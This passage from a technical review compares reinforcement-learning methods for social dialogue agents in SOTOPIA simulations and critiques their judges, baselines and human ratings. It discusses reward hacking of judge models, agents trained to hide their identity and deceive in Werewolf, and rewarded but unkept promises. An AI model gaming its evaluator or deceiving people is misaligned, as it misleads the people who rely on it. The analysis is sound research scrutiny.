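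On the hard tasks, GPT-4 rated the best model 0.18 points below itself, whereas human raters put it almost a full point below GPT-4. GPT-4 scored every model higher than people did, by 0.36 points for untrained Mistral, 0.64 for itself, 1.27 for the clone and 1.42 for the combination. Most of the increase in this gap after training therefore appeared with cloning, before the model had trained on any of its own conversations. The clone had learned from conversations that GPT-4 had written and selected for their high scores. This may have taught it to sound successful to GPT-4 without teaching it everything that made GPT-4 successful with human raters. The correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores also fell, from 0.76 for untrained Mistral to 0.58 for the combination.

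Human raters scored the combination 0.74 points higher than the plain clone, but with only 28 conversations, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). In a larger sample of 140 hard conversations scored by GPT-4, the clone averaged 5.25 and the combination 5.34. The evidence that filtered self-training improved the clone on hard tasks is therefore weak, although the gain across all tasks was larger.

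The human raters also scored the partner, GPT-3.5, which averaged 3.64 when it talked to GPT-4 and 5.55 when it talked to the best trained model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the trained models were more likely to reach agreements that satisfied both sides. But the best trained model averaged only 4.29, less than its partner, while GPT-4 scored higher than its partner, so the trained model may also have conceded too much.

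### Effects outside the goal score

Wang and colleagues tested safety in one scenario, where one character wants to injure a third person and the other wants to prevent it, using nine conversations per model in each role. As the would-be attacker, untrained Mistral used 3.6 toxic words on average, the clone 7.5, the combination 0.9, and GPT-4 0.3. The clone expressed an intention to injure the person in all nine conversations, while the combination and GPT-4 each did so in four.

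This result was surprising because nothing in the training rewarded safety and the character's goal was to hurt someone. A model that had only become better at pursuing its goal should have done worse on this test. Part of the clone's increase may come from talking more, since untrained Mistral kept up a proper conversation only 22% of the time. Nine conversations in a single scenario are also too few to conclude that filtered self-training makes clones safer.

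The models also took MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Mistral scored 49.2% before training, 47.5% after cloning, and 48.6% after cloning and filtered self-training combined. Filtered self-training alone improved its social performance slightly but lowered its MMLU score to 43.5%, a considerable loss of general knowledge.

In another test, a clone failed to pick up a tactic that its demonstrator, GPT-4, used well. Each character had to reveal a secret without admitting it was their own. GPT-4 would present the secret as something that had happened to a friend, and GPT-3.5 picked up this tactic from GPT-4 during the conversation. The clone usually didn't mention the secret, and when it did, it openly revealed that the secret was its own.

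### How Sotopia-RL rewards a single utterance

Filtered self-training gives every utterance in a successful conversation the same weight, even pointless ones. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu and colleagues instead label each utterance separately after the conversation ends.

For conversations on 100 scenarios, GPT-4o gave every utterance a contribution score Aₜ between 0 and 1. The researchers multiplied this by the final goal score G to get the utterance's label:

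rₜ = G × Aₜ

If a conversation ends with a goal score of 8, an utterance with a contribution of 0.5 gets a label of 4. If the conversation ends with a score of 2, no utterance can get a label above 2. An excellent remark to a stubborn partner can therefore get a lower label than an ordinary remark to an easy one, so this method reduces the credit assignment problem but doesn't remove it.

Yu and colleagues repeated the labelling for two of SOTOPIA's other dimensions, relationship and knowledge. They rescaled each of the three sets of labels to between 0 and 1, averaged them, and trained the reward model to predict the average. Both the reward model and the policy started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba.

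After cloning, the policy was trained with GRPO on single replies. The conversation didn't continue after a reply, so anything the policy learned about long-term effects had to come through the reward model. Cloning took about one hour on one graphics processor, far less than the 20 processor-hours for the reward model and the 192 for GRPO.

The next table gives goal scores on the hard tasks, with GPT-4o as the judge and the clone as the partner.

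| Training | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Cloning | 6.76 |
| Cloning, then filtered self-training | 6.84 |
| Rewards: every utterance gets the full goal score | 5.61 |
| Rewards: one chosen utterance gets the full goal score | 6.64 |
| Rewards: the utterances share out the goal score | 6.74 |
| Rewards: all three dimensions, labelled without hindsight | 6.69 |
| Rewards: goal only, each utterance rated separately | 7.21 |
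| Rewards: relationship only, each utterance rated separately | 7.24 |
| Rewards: goal, relationship and knowledge (full method) | 7.81 |

Reinforcement learning with poor credit assignment made the policy worse. When every utterance received the same reward, the policy ended up more than a point below the clone it had started from. A likely reason is that these labels train a reward model to score how well the conversation is going, which depends on the history. GRPO compares 16 replies to the same history, and such a reward model can barely distinguish between them. GRPO then divides the small, mostly meaningless differences in reward by their standard deviation, which turns them into full-sized updates.

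Letting GPT-4o see the whole conversation mattered about as much. When it labelled each utterance without seeing the rest of the conversation, the full procedure did no better than cloning. In the earlier example of Sam and Mia, a question about when Mia's commitments end might look like small talk until she answers it. A labeller given her answer can credit the question with making the trip possible.

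Rewarding only the relationship raised the goal score as much as rewarding only the goal. This may be because being pleasant gets people what they want in these scenarios, or because a judge with a good impression of a speaker gives higher scores on everything.

The benefit of combining three dimensions is less certain than it appears from the table. Doubling the weight of any one of them gave goal scores between 7.05 and 7.41, and adding believability as a fourth gave 6.30. It is hard to see why doubling one weight would lower the score by up to three quarters of a point, unless part of the difference is chance variation between training runs. Yu and colleagues report that the full method's advantage is statistically significant, but their test compares scores on the same tasks and doesn't measure how much the result would vary if they trained the model again.

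### Did the model exploit its judge?

Yu and colleagues claim that these gains don't come from reward hacking, which they define as improvement limited to one partner or one judge, or that disappears with people. They make a good case about judges. When they replaced GPT-4o as judge with four other models, the full method still beat the clone by 0.86 to 1.49 points, so its advantage can't have relied on a quirk of GPT-4o alone.

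Their human ratings support only part of the claim.

| Training | GPT-4o's goal score | Human raters' goal score |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, then filtered self-training | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Goal-only rewards | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Full method | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Human raters scored the model trained with goal-only rewards 0.39 points above the one trained by filtered self-training, close to the 0.37 difference in the GPT-4o judge's scores. Adding relationship and knowledge rewards raised the judge's score by another 0.60 but the human score by only 0.09, so most of the full method's gain over goal-only rewards didn't appear in the human ratings. Four raters from within the project scored only 28 conversations per method, with two raters per conversation, so differences of this size could easily be chance. The table of human ratings also has no row for the plain clone, so it doesn't directly confirm that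 people prefer the rewarded model to the clone.

Human and GPT-4o scores correlated most strongly for the full method, at 0.87. This is compatible with the larger gap, because correlation measures whether two raters rank conversations in the same order. A judge that scored every conversation two points higher than people did would still correlate perfectly with them.

The judge's scores may partly reflect length. The clone averaged 37 words per utterance and 14 turns per conversation, while the full method averaged 77 words and nearly the maximum of 20 turns. Yu and colleagues rightly present this as evidence that the model hadn't collapsed into short, formulaic replies. But 20 turns of 77 words each may not feel natural in a conversation between friends.

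They also used the reward model more simply, by having the clone write several replies and sending the highest-scoring one. This raised the goal score only from 6.76 to 6.85, compared with 7.81 after GRPO. If the reward model helped mainly by picking out the better replies among those the clone already writes, this selection should have raised the score more. GRPO seems to have moved the policy towards replies that the clone rarely produces, which may well be longer ones.

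The agent trained with the full method was also worse at keeping secrets than the clone. Across all tasks, its secrecy score was −0.61, compared with −0.09 for the clone, and with one of the other weightings the score was −1.31. The reward favoured exchanging information and building closeness, but had no term for keeping secrets. This is a mild case of a common problem in which training damages something the reward leaves out.

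### Did it go beyond imitating GPT-4o?

The paper also claims that its method is more than distillation, which transfers a large model's abilities to a smaller one. With GPT-4o as the partner, the paper's model scored 7.17 on the hard tasks and GPT-4o scored 6.97. The paper argues that a model that only copied GPT-4o could at best have equalled its score.

Clones trained on selected conversations can outperform their demonstrator's average, so that argument doesn't hold for them. In *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model to imitate GPT-4o's highest-scoring conversations. It scored 7.11 with the same partner and judge, before any reinforcement learning. Their clone plans a strategy before it speaks, which probably accounts for some of the difference, but it learned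 to do that from GPT-4o too.

The lead over GPT-4o may also be fragile. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, re-ran the official Sotopia-RL code on their own hardware and got a score of 6.68, below GPT-4o's. Yu and colleagues report 7.17 in one table and 7.39 in another for what appears to be the same test.

The paper's comparison with its own clone is more convincing. With GPT-4o as the partner, the clone scored 5.91, far below either figure for the rewarded model. The model clearly learned something from the rewards that copying GPT-4o's replies had not taught it. But GPT-4o also wrote the labels behind those rewards, so the model may well have learned GPT-4o's own judgement of what makes a good reply. As the previous section explained, judging a reply can be easier than writing one, and when it is, training on a model's judgements can produce a better speaker than training on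 its replies.

### SDPO: correcting a stretch of conversation

To use preference optimisation on dialogue, researchers have to decide how much of a conversation to compare. Comparing single replies ignores what follows from them. If training compares whole conversations, it also discourages good remarks made in bad ones. *SDPO* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares segments of a few turns.

Training starts with a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that has already been trained to imitate GPT-4 Turbo. When one of its conversations gets a goal score below 7, GPT-4o identifies the turn where it went wrong. The model replays the conversation five times from just before that turn, and the best replay becomes the positive example if it scores higher than the original. GPT-4o then selects the turns responsible for the higher score, which are paired with the same number of turns from the failed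 conversation.

In one example, Isabelle wants to go camping and Amara doesn't. In the failed version, Isabelle calls a hotel near a park a great compromise, gives up on her goal, and scores 2. In the replay, she agrees to the park but suggests one comfortable night of camping if Amara is willing to try it. Amara becomes curious, and Isabelle scores 6.

The loss for a pair of segments is

L = −log σ( β Σₜ [ log π(yₜ⁺)/π_clone(yₜ⁺) − log π(yₜ⁻)/π_clone(yₜ⁻) ] )

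where yₜ⁺ and yₜ⁻ are the model's utterances in the better and worse segments, each given its own history, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This is the loss that DPO uses for single replies, extended to several turns. The equal lengths have a mathematical purpose. In the derivation, each turn's reward includes an unknown constant, β log Z. If one side had seven turns and the other had five, two of these constants would remain in the formula. With equal numbers of turns they cancel.

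On all tasks, with GPT-4o as the partner, the clone scored 7.53, below the untrained Llama model's 7.70. Preference optimisation on single replies raised the clone's score to 7.80, the better of two methods that compare whole conversations raised it to 8.02, and SDPO raised it to 8.13. SDPO's lead over the better whole-conversation method is small for a single test run. Fine-tuning on the preferred examples alone reached only 7.65, so most of the gain came from also training on the rejected examples. This agrees with the theoretical result that negative examples help when they are chosen by quality.

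### AMPO: learning when to think

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, train a model to choose how much to reason before it speaks. The model has four modes, and in the simplest it replies at once. In the others, it first works through a fixed series of steps, which range from considering the partner's intention to proposing several strategies and imagining how each would turn out. Training starts with behaviour cloning on a stronger model's examples of all four modes.

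In the reinforcement learning stage, a judge model estimates how much each reply advances the goal, and a penalty reduces the reward for overlong replies. With ordinary GRPO, the model drifted towards using the most elaborate mode for everything. The paper's algorithm, AMPO, adds a second advantage that compares each mode's average reward with those of the others. If all the replies earn the same reward, this term favours the modes that use fewer words.

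The trained model reasoned most in the early turns. It used the most elaborate mode in 53% of the first four turns and replied immediately in half of the turns from the 14th onwards. It averaged 647 tokens per turn, compared with 905 for GRPO.

On the hard tasks with GPT-4o as the partner, the untrained Qwen model scored 5.90, the clone 7.15, GRPO 7.20 and AMPO 7.50. Learning to reason by imitation raised the score by 1.25 points, and AMPO added another 0.35. Ordinary GRPO added only 0.05 with this partner, although it added 0.30 when the model talked to a copy of itself. Three human raters compared conversations in pairs and preferred AMPO to both the clone and GRPO on goals, relationships and material benefits.

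Length alone evidently doesn't guarantee a high score from GPT-4o, the judge in Wang, Li and colleagues' experiments. Without the length penalty, their model produced 1,617 tokens per turn, and its goal score when talking to itself fell from 7.85 to 7.56. But they introduced the penalty because early versions of the model wrote longer answers without any better strategy, so rewards of this kind do seem to encourage length.

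### SAVOIR: what would happen without this remark?

Sotopia-RL uses GPT-4o to judge which utterances mattered. Feng and colleagues object that these judgments have no principled basis and credit an utterance for what happened to follow it rather than for the opportunities it created. They instead estimate each utterance's contribution by experiment.

They take a subset S of the speaker's utterances, keep the partner's replies to them, and delete the rest. Two models then continue the conversation from this shortened history, twice, and the average final score is the value v(S). The contribution of an utterance is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. It is the average of

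v(S with the utterance) − v(S without it)

over every order in which the speaker's utterances could join the conversation.

An example with three utterances has six possible orders. The second utterance adds 1.2 points in the two orders where it comes first, 0.8 when it follows only the first utterance, 1.0 when it follows only the third, and 0.6 in the two orders where it comes last. Its Shapley value is the average, 5.4/6, or 0.9. It adds less when it follows the others because they already provide part of the same gain.

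The number of subsets doubles with every utterance, so Feng and colleagues estimate the values from a sample. For a speaker with eight utterances, their formula gives 98 subsets and therefore 196 simulated continuations. This extra computation is needed only while preparing the reward model, which then runs as fast as any other. A more basic problem is that deleting utterances can leave a conversation that makes no sense. If the invitation is deleted but Amara's reply, "that sounds fun", remains, the continuation depends on how a model handles an incoherent transcript as well as on the invitation's value.

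SAVOIR scored 7.18 on the hard tasks with GPT-4o as the partner. That is half a point higher than Sotopia-RL scored when Feng and colleagues re-ran it, but almost the same as the 7.17 Yu and colleagues reported for Sotopia-RL. Feng and colleagues give no score for a clone, so their results can't show how much their rewards add to imitation. Five expert raters found SAVOIR's replies more strategic than Sotopia-RL's, at 4.06 against 3.41 out of 5. Raters were told to give the top rating only to replies that combined several tactics, such as anchoring and framing, so they were partly scoring how much technique a reply displayed.

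### Hierarchical rewards and a noisy judge

Wang, Chong and colleagues published a method in August 2026 that separates planning from speaking. The model first reasons about the situation and writes a strategy with an objective for the turn, then writes a reply based on that strategy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewards both steps during training and GPT-4o scores the tests, which makes it harder for the model to score well by exploiting one judge's quirks.

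A reply's basic reward depends on how far it moves the goal score, relative to how far the score could move in that direction. A reply that leaves the score unchanged gets 0.5. A reply that raises the score from 6 to 8 gains half of the possible 4 points and gets 0.75, while one that lowers it from 6 to 3 loses half of the 6 points and gets 0.25.

One study found that judge models' scores can change when a conversation is altered trivially, such as by adding a space or changing a punctuation mark. It tested eight such versions of each of 50 conversations. The variance of the scores for a conversation ranged from 0 to 0.6 (a standard deviation of almost 0.8 points). This is a serious problem for GRPO, which magnifies such accidental differences when all the replies are about equally good.

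Their solution is to use the goal reward only when the variance among the replies exceeds a threshold, with 0.3 working best. Below the threshold, the judge instead rates how well each reply carries out the strategy. The reward also falls when a reply shares many two-word sequences with the speaker's previous turn, because rewarded models tend to repeat themselves. Removing this penalty barely changed the goal score, from 7.63 to 7.59, so the penalty doesn't explain the method's results. The goal score may also be a poor measure of how tiresome repetition is.

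### How much the rewards added

For four of these methods, a behaviour-cloned model was tested with GPT-4o as both partner and judge. The column for simpler rewards shows results for a more basic method from the same experiments: goal-only rewards for Sotopia-RL and the hierarchical method, ordinary GRPO for AMPO, and single-reply preferences for SDPO.

| Method | Tasks | Before training | Clone | Clone with simpler rewards | Clone with full method |
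|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-RL | Hard | not reported | 5.91 | 6.57 | 7.39 |
| AMPO (Qwen) | Hard | 5.90 | 7.15 | 7.20 | 7.50 |
| Hierarchical | Hard | 5.91 | 7.11 | 7.23 | 7.65 |
| SDPO (Llama) | All | 7.70 | 7.53 | 7.80 | 8.13 |

Differences between the clones explain much of the variation in the first three rows, which all use the same 7-billion-parameter model. Sotopia-RL's clone, which speaks without reasoning first, scored about the same as other teams' untrained versions of that model, and rewards then added almost 1.5 points. The AMPO and hierarchical clones had learned to reason before speaking, so they scored above 7 from imitation alone. The full methods added about half a point or less to these scores, and simple goal rewards added around a tenth of a point. Rewards therefore appear to matter far more than demonstrations in Sotopia-RL, but in the other two experiments better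 demonstrations contributed more than twice as much as rewards did.

These teams used different training data and different numbers of test conversations, so small differences between rows mean little. The next section covers SocialRL's re-evaluation of these methods on a common test.

### The limits of a shared judge and simulated partners

Random error in the judge matters much less in testing than in training. A standard deviation of 0.8 points per conversation falls to less than 0.07 for an average over 140 conversations. With a fixed judge and partner, researchers can detect fairly small differences between a clone and its successor trained with rewards, at little expense. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that favours one of the two models. GPT-4 overrated its clone by twice as much as it overrated itself, and extra conversations would not have revealed this without human raters.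 Using several judge models protects against the peculiarities of one, but not against preferences they all share.

Partners have received less attention than judges, and the results so far are not reassuring. Sotopia-RL's advantage over the behaviour-cloned model was 1.48 points when the partner was GPT-4o and 0.99 when the partner was the cloned model, which was itself trained to imitate GPT-4o. The advantage was smaller with three unrelated partners, at 0.76 with a larger Qwen model, 0.38 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One would expect this pattern if the model had partly learned how to get GPT-4o to agree with it.

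Stronger partners are also harder to win over. SAVOIR's goal score on the hard tasks was 6.64 against Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was 11% lower against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 18% lower against Gemini 3 Pro. A behaviour-cloned agent's score might have dropped as much, but Feng and colleagues didn't test one.

Human ratings don't solve this problem, because the raters in these experiments read conversations between models. They could check whether the judge was right that Sam had persuaded Mia, but not whether a real friend would have given in when the simulated Mia did.

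## Simulated social scenarios: rewards for whole conversations

Benjamin takes too long over his turns in a board game, and his friend Ethan's goal is to get him to play faster without offending him. When Benjamin admits that he is overthinking and asks for ten more seconds, Ethan replies, "Sure, take your time. We understand." Taken alone, this reply is good because it is warm and answers what Benjamin said. But it also removes the pressure to hurry, and Ethan never asks him to speed up.

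Sotopia-RL, which trains on single replies, relies on its reward model to predict a reply's later consequences. Training on whole conversations lets the scene play out and uses the result to make the early turns more or less likely. This can work better than behaviour cloning, but in the most direct comparison it did so only when a model also scored every turn.

### How a late result reaches an early turn

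In PPO, the value network estimates V(s), the reward still to come after the history s. Each turn gets credit for changing that estimate:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is any reward for the turn itself, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. Suppose the network estimates Ethan's prospects at 0.30. If he proposes a timer and Benjamin agrees, they might rise to 0.60. With γ = 0.95 and no reward for the turn itself, δ is 0.57 − 0.30, or +0.27. If "take your time" lowers them to 0.20, δ is 0.19 − 0.30, or −0.11, so the friendly reply loses credit well before the conversation ends.

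The network has to learn these estimates from finished conversations, and early in training they are poor. The advantage therefore also includes later surprises:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

This is generalised advantage estimation. If γ and λ are both 0.95, a surprise one turn later counts for 90% of its value, and a surprise ten turns later counts for 36%. With a lower λ, the estimate relies more on the value network. With a higher λ, it relies more on the rewards actually received, which are noisier.

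Training can also use changes in the simulated partner's emotional state, if that state is explicit. In *EIBench* (2026), the simulator updates the user's distress and willingness to engage after every reply, and training rewards replies that improve them, whatever the final outcome. This reward gives quick feedback, but on its own it would probably reward "take your time" too.

### SocialRL's scores for each turn

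*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines PPO on whole conversations with a score for every turn. After each reply, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria for each of six dimensions and marks the reply against them. Two dimensions concern the goal (whether the reply advances it, and whether the tactic suits the moment), and two concern the relationship (tact, and staying in character). The other two cover whether the reply follows from the conversation and whether it is concise and natural.

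A dimension's score is the share of its criteria that the reply passes. The scoring model classifies the conversation as early, middle or late stage and weights the dimensions accordingly. Coherence, character and rapport count most in the early stage, and goal and strategy count most in the middle. In the late stage, the weights balance closing the deal with keeping the relationship. Each turn's reward is 0.3 times the weighted score, plus the full outcome reward on the last turn.

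Turn scores can outweigh the outcome reward despite the small factor of 0.3, because they add up over a conversation. If success earns an outcome reward of 1, a 15-turn conversation that passed every criterion would earn 4.5 points for its turns, before discounting, and 1 for achieving the goal. A policy could gain by prolonging a pleasant conversation, although one dimension penalises needless stalling. The imbalance is smaller if most replies pass most criteria, since training responds to differences in reward rather than its total.

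### Five ways of training the same model

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested several methods on Qwen2.5-7B, using 259 held-out scenarios and four partner models. The judge, DeepSeek-v4-flash, counted a goal as achieved only if it could quote the partner's clear agreement, so a polite "That sounds nice" did not count. Relationship change is scored from −100 to 100. The last column of the table gives goal scores on SOTOPIA's hard tasks, and all figures are averages over the four partners.

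| Training | Goals achieved | Relationship change | Hard tasks (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 31.1 | 4.55 |
| Cloning | 47.4% | 29.2 | 4.68 |
| SDPO | 43.9% | 31.0 | 4.35 |
| Sotopia-RL | 48.6% | 26.0 | 5.09 |
| ArCHer | 41.6% | 29.4 | 4.71 |
| SocialRL | 52.3% | 35.8 | 5.99 |
| GPT-5.5, for reference | 69.0% | 38.8 | 7.99 |

SocialRL scored 4.9 points higher than cloning on achieving goals and was the only method to improve the relationship score. It also led by 4.9 points on AgentSense, a separate set of scenarios from film and television scripts.

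But training with rewards or preferences did not always beat cloning. SDPO, the preference method, achieved fewer goals than the clone. ArCHer, which learns a value for each turn from the final outcome alone, also did worse than the clone and slightly worse than the untrained model. Sotopia-RL beat the clone by 1.2 points but had the lowest relationship score.

The SDPO result conflicts with the tests by Kong and colleagues, where SDPO clearly beat its clone. Wang, Wang and colleagues re-implemented the competing methods, and a team often tunes its own method more carefully than its rivals'. The ArCHer result is easier to believe because a second experiment supports it. With GPT-5.5 as the partner, the untrained model achieved 52.5% of goals, the clone 57.9% and SocialRL 63.3%. When the researchers removed the turn scores, leaving only the outcome reward, SocialRL achieved only 53.2%.

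Nearly all of SocialRL's gain therefore depended on the turn scores. Removing only the goal-advancement dimension reduced the goal result to 55.3%, below the clone. Removing tact left the goal result at 61.8% but reduced relationship change from 51.6 to 40.1. Equal weights throughout the conversation gave 58.7%, barely better than cloning. The researchers did not train single replies with the same six scores, so it is unclear how much training on whole conversations contributed.

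The clone was also a weak baseline. It learned from about 1,000 conversations generated by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, whereas the turn scores came from a model released two years later. GPT-5.5 achieved 69.0% of goals on the same test, so a clone of it might have closed much of the gap without any rewards.

The choice of starting model mattered as much as the training. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters achieved 52.4% of goals without SocialRL, about the same as Qwen2.5-7B after SocialRL. The training also made some models worse with some partners. On the hard tasks with GPT-5.5 as the partner, it lowered the score of Qwen3-8B from 6.58 to 5.94 and that of Google's Gemma-3-4B from 7.05 to 6.22.

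### The board game after training

The scene with Ethan and Benjamin comes from SocialRL's tests, with GPT-5.5 as Benjamin. When the untrained model plays Ethan, Benjamin eventually sets himself a one-minute limit, and Ethan just thanks him. The judge scored Ethan 0 on the goal because he had proposed nothing.

In the trained model's version, Ethan says, "Let's set a quick timer for your next turn". Benjamin asks for ninety seconds, and Ethan agrees, adding "no deep dives". Benjamin then makes his move and asks Ethan to nudge him if he slows down again. This time the goal score was 1, and the relationship improved by the same amount in both versions.

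Wang, Wang and colleagues present this as a long-term strategy, but the two conversations started differently. In the trained model's version, Benjamin's first line invites the others to call a timer if he stalls again. Ethan did well to take up the offer, but the untrained model's version contained no such offer. A fair comparison would give both models the same opening and repeat the scene many times.

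The researchers also acknowledge that their policies still sometimes compromise too much, respond rigidly to unexpected moves, and lose track of earlier information in very long conversations. Excessive compromise is unsurprising when a scorer rewards tact at every turn, and the researchers suggest setting a minimum outcome below which the model shouldn't concede. The rigid responses resemble the drift that affects clones, except that here the unfamiliarity comes from the partner's moves.

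### PPO or GRPO?

GRPO compares a result with the average of a group, whereas PPO compares it with the value network's prediction for that particular history. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that this difference matters more in conversation than in tasks where every attempt faces a similar situation. By the eighth turn, one conversation may be close to agreement and another close to a quarrel.

Suppose half the conversations at that turn would end with a reward of 0.8 and half with 0.2, so the average is 0.5. In one of the low-reward conversations, a good apology from Ethan raises the final reward to 0.35. GRPO makes the apology less likely because 0.35 is below the average of 0.5, whereas PPO with an accurate value network makes it more likely because 0.35 is above the 0.2 expected for that conversation.

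Such errors cancel out over enough conversations, because GRPO is also too generous to poor remarks in conversations that were going well. The cost is extra noise in the gradient. Under simplifying assumptions, and ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the researchers derive the extra variance as

Δ = Σₘ E[ ‖Uₘ‖² (V(sₘ₋₁) − μ₀Dₘ)² ]

where Uₘ is the gradient of the log probability of the utterance at turn m. The product μ₀Dₘ is GRPO's baseline, the average reward per turn multiplied by the discounted number of turns left. The bracket measures how far this general expectation is from the right one for the history. However, the value network's own errors add noise of the same form, so PPO has the advantage only if those errors are smaller than GRPO's mismatch.

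In the experiment, PPO achieved 63.3% of goals with GPT-5.5 as the partner. GRPO with the same rewards achieved 53.4%, less than cloning. SocialRL samples four conversations per scenario. If the GRPO run did too, its group averages would have been unusually noisy, because the work described earlier used much larger groups of 16 or 64 samples.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained the same Qwen model to comfort simulated users, and neither PPO nor GRPO was consistently better. The reward was the user's emotion score at the end of the conversation, and the untrained model averaged 13.3 out of 100. When the model wrote out its thoughts before each reply, PPO reached 79.2 and GRPO 72.0. Without written thoughts, GRPO reached 68.3 and PPO 61.7. PPO's advantage in SocialRL therefore probably doesn't hold for dialogue in general. *RLVER* doesn't include a model trained to imitate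 comforting conversations, so we can't tell from it whether either algorithm beats imitation.

### One model in every role

SocialRL trains one speaker against separate partner models. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use self-play instead. In their method, OMAR, copies of one model play every participant and learn from all the roles at once. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on SOTOPIA scenarios with up to five turns per speaker. After each conversation, GPT-5 rated both characters on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions, and each character's combined rating was its reward.

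GRPO doesn't suit this arrangement because the members of the group are no longer independent attempts at one task. In a sale, normalising rewards within the group would compare the seller with the buyer. Jiang and colleagues therefore use PPO, and they assign credit in two steps because treating the conversation as one long string of tokens made training unstable. They first treat each turn as a single step and pass the final reward back over the handful of turns, which gives each turn an advantage. They then use that advantage as a reward at the end of the turn and spread it over the turn's tokens.

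If both sides of a sale improve equally, their average score may not rise. Jiang and colleagues therefore placed the trained model in 100 conversations with the untrained one, and did the same with a model trained by Sotopia-RL. With GPT-5-Chat as the judge, OMAR showed moderate gains over both on the SOTOPIA dimensions they report. Its lead was larger on qualities not named in the reward, especially willingness to compromise. In one example, a seller wants $2.00 a pound for her apples and the buyer wants to pay $1.50. The seller offers $1.80 with delivery in return for a bulk order.

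These results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. OMAR began with supervised fine-tuning, but its opponent in the arena was the original Qwen model, so some of OMAR's advantage may come from the fine-tuning.

The reward may also encourage characters to make promises they don't have to keep. Another character persuades a friend to eat fried chicken tonight by promising a salad bar tomorrow. Jiang and colleagues count this as strategic commitment, but the conversation ends before the next day, so the reward would be the same if the character never kept the promise.

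### Werewolf

Jiang and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on Werewolf. A few players are secretly werewolves and know each other, and the rest are villagers, who don't know anyone else's role. The players talk and vote to eliminate someone each round. The villagers win by eliminating every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they are at least as numerous as the villagers. Each player on the winning side earned a reward of 1, or 0.75 if the others had eliminated that player earlier, and the losers earned 0.

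With the trained model, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. This result is more convincing than the SOTOPIA ratings because it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. But the model had first learned from games played by human experts, and again there is no result for the clone alone, so it is unclear how much the rewards added. The paper also gives no matching win rate for villagers, whose task is to detect deception.

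Surviving werewolves hid their identity in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for eliminated werewolves. Surviving villagers recognised deception in 51% of interactions, compared with 34% for eliminated villagers. These differences suggest which skills help a player survive, but they don't show that training produced those skills.

### How self-play broke down

Players can earn a reward for winning without making sense. One side always wins at Werewolf, so even if every player talks nonsense, about half of what they say is still rewarded. Bad turns in ordinary conversations can also get undeserved credit. Jiang and colleagues often saw their models repeat the game's instructions, mix several languages or speak in other odd styles. The same model plays every role, so there is no outside partner to react with confusion.

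Copies of one model can fall into such habits without any training. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes long conversations in which GPT-4o mini and Gemini kept affirming each other, Nemotron repeated slogans, and GPT-4.1 nano settled into a fixed pattern of paraphrasing. These examples are a small selection, but they suggest that models can already have such tendencies when self-play begins, and that a poorly designed reward can then strengthen them.

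OMAR needed three protections. The first was to start with behaviour cloning, which taught the model the right format and plausible play before reinforcement learning began. For Werewolf, the demonstrations came from *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), for which 17 experienced players supplied 331 games with annotations that included the reasons for their decisions.

Second, GPT-5 checked that each turn was natural, showed some reasoning, followed the format and avoided known signs of degeneration. A turn that failed received zero reward, even if its side won. Third, the researchers stopped training when too many turns failed these checks or when the model's word choice kept growing more random, which limits the damage but doesn't correct the reward that caused it.

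Without these measures, training easily failed. Jiang and colleagues still conclude that rich social intelligence can emerge without human supervision, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that their training used expert demonstrations and a stronger model to check every turn. Their results are better evidence that self-play can build on imitation than that it can replace imitation.

### EPO: training only the strategist

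Another way to protect a model's language is to train a separate model to choose the strategy. *EPO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to suggest a strategy at each turn, such as creating urgency in a sale. A second model, which stays unchanged, reads the suggestion and writes the reply. The second model can ignore bad suggestions, but Wang, Chong and colleagues point out that nothing in EPO ensures that it follows good ones.

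The table shows goal scores on the hard SOTOPIA tasks, with GPT-4o as the judge. Both speakers used the same dialogue model and the same strategist, if any.

| Strategist | GPT-4o speaks | Llama 70B speaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 4.98 |
| Llama 8B, untrained | 6.50 | 5.88 |
| Trained by imitation | 6.76 | 6.96 |
| Trained with rewards | 7.20 | 7.07 |
| Trained with rewards and self-play | 7.78 | 7.48 |

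Training with rewards scored 0.44 points higher than imitation when GPT-4o produced the replies, but only 0.11 points higher when Llama did. Adding self-play raised scores further in both cases. The advantage of rewards was larger when one Llama 8B model produced both the strategy and the reply. That model scored 5.51 after imitation and 6.81 after training with rewards.

In EPO, however, reinforcement learning closely resembles behaviour cloning. GPT-4o labels each strategy as critical to the result (1) or not (0). The advantage is the discounted sum of these labels from that turn onwards, divided by the largest such sum in the conversation. It is never negative, so training can make a strategy more likely but never directly makes one less likely. The initial training data also came from GPT-4 Turbo, so the first round of reinforcement seems to be imitation that gives more weight to useful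 strategies. This may be why adding a cloning stage beforehand raised the score only from 7.20 to 7.26. Starting from a cloned model was also less necessary than in OMAR because EPO's training couldn't damage the speaker's language.

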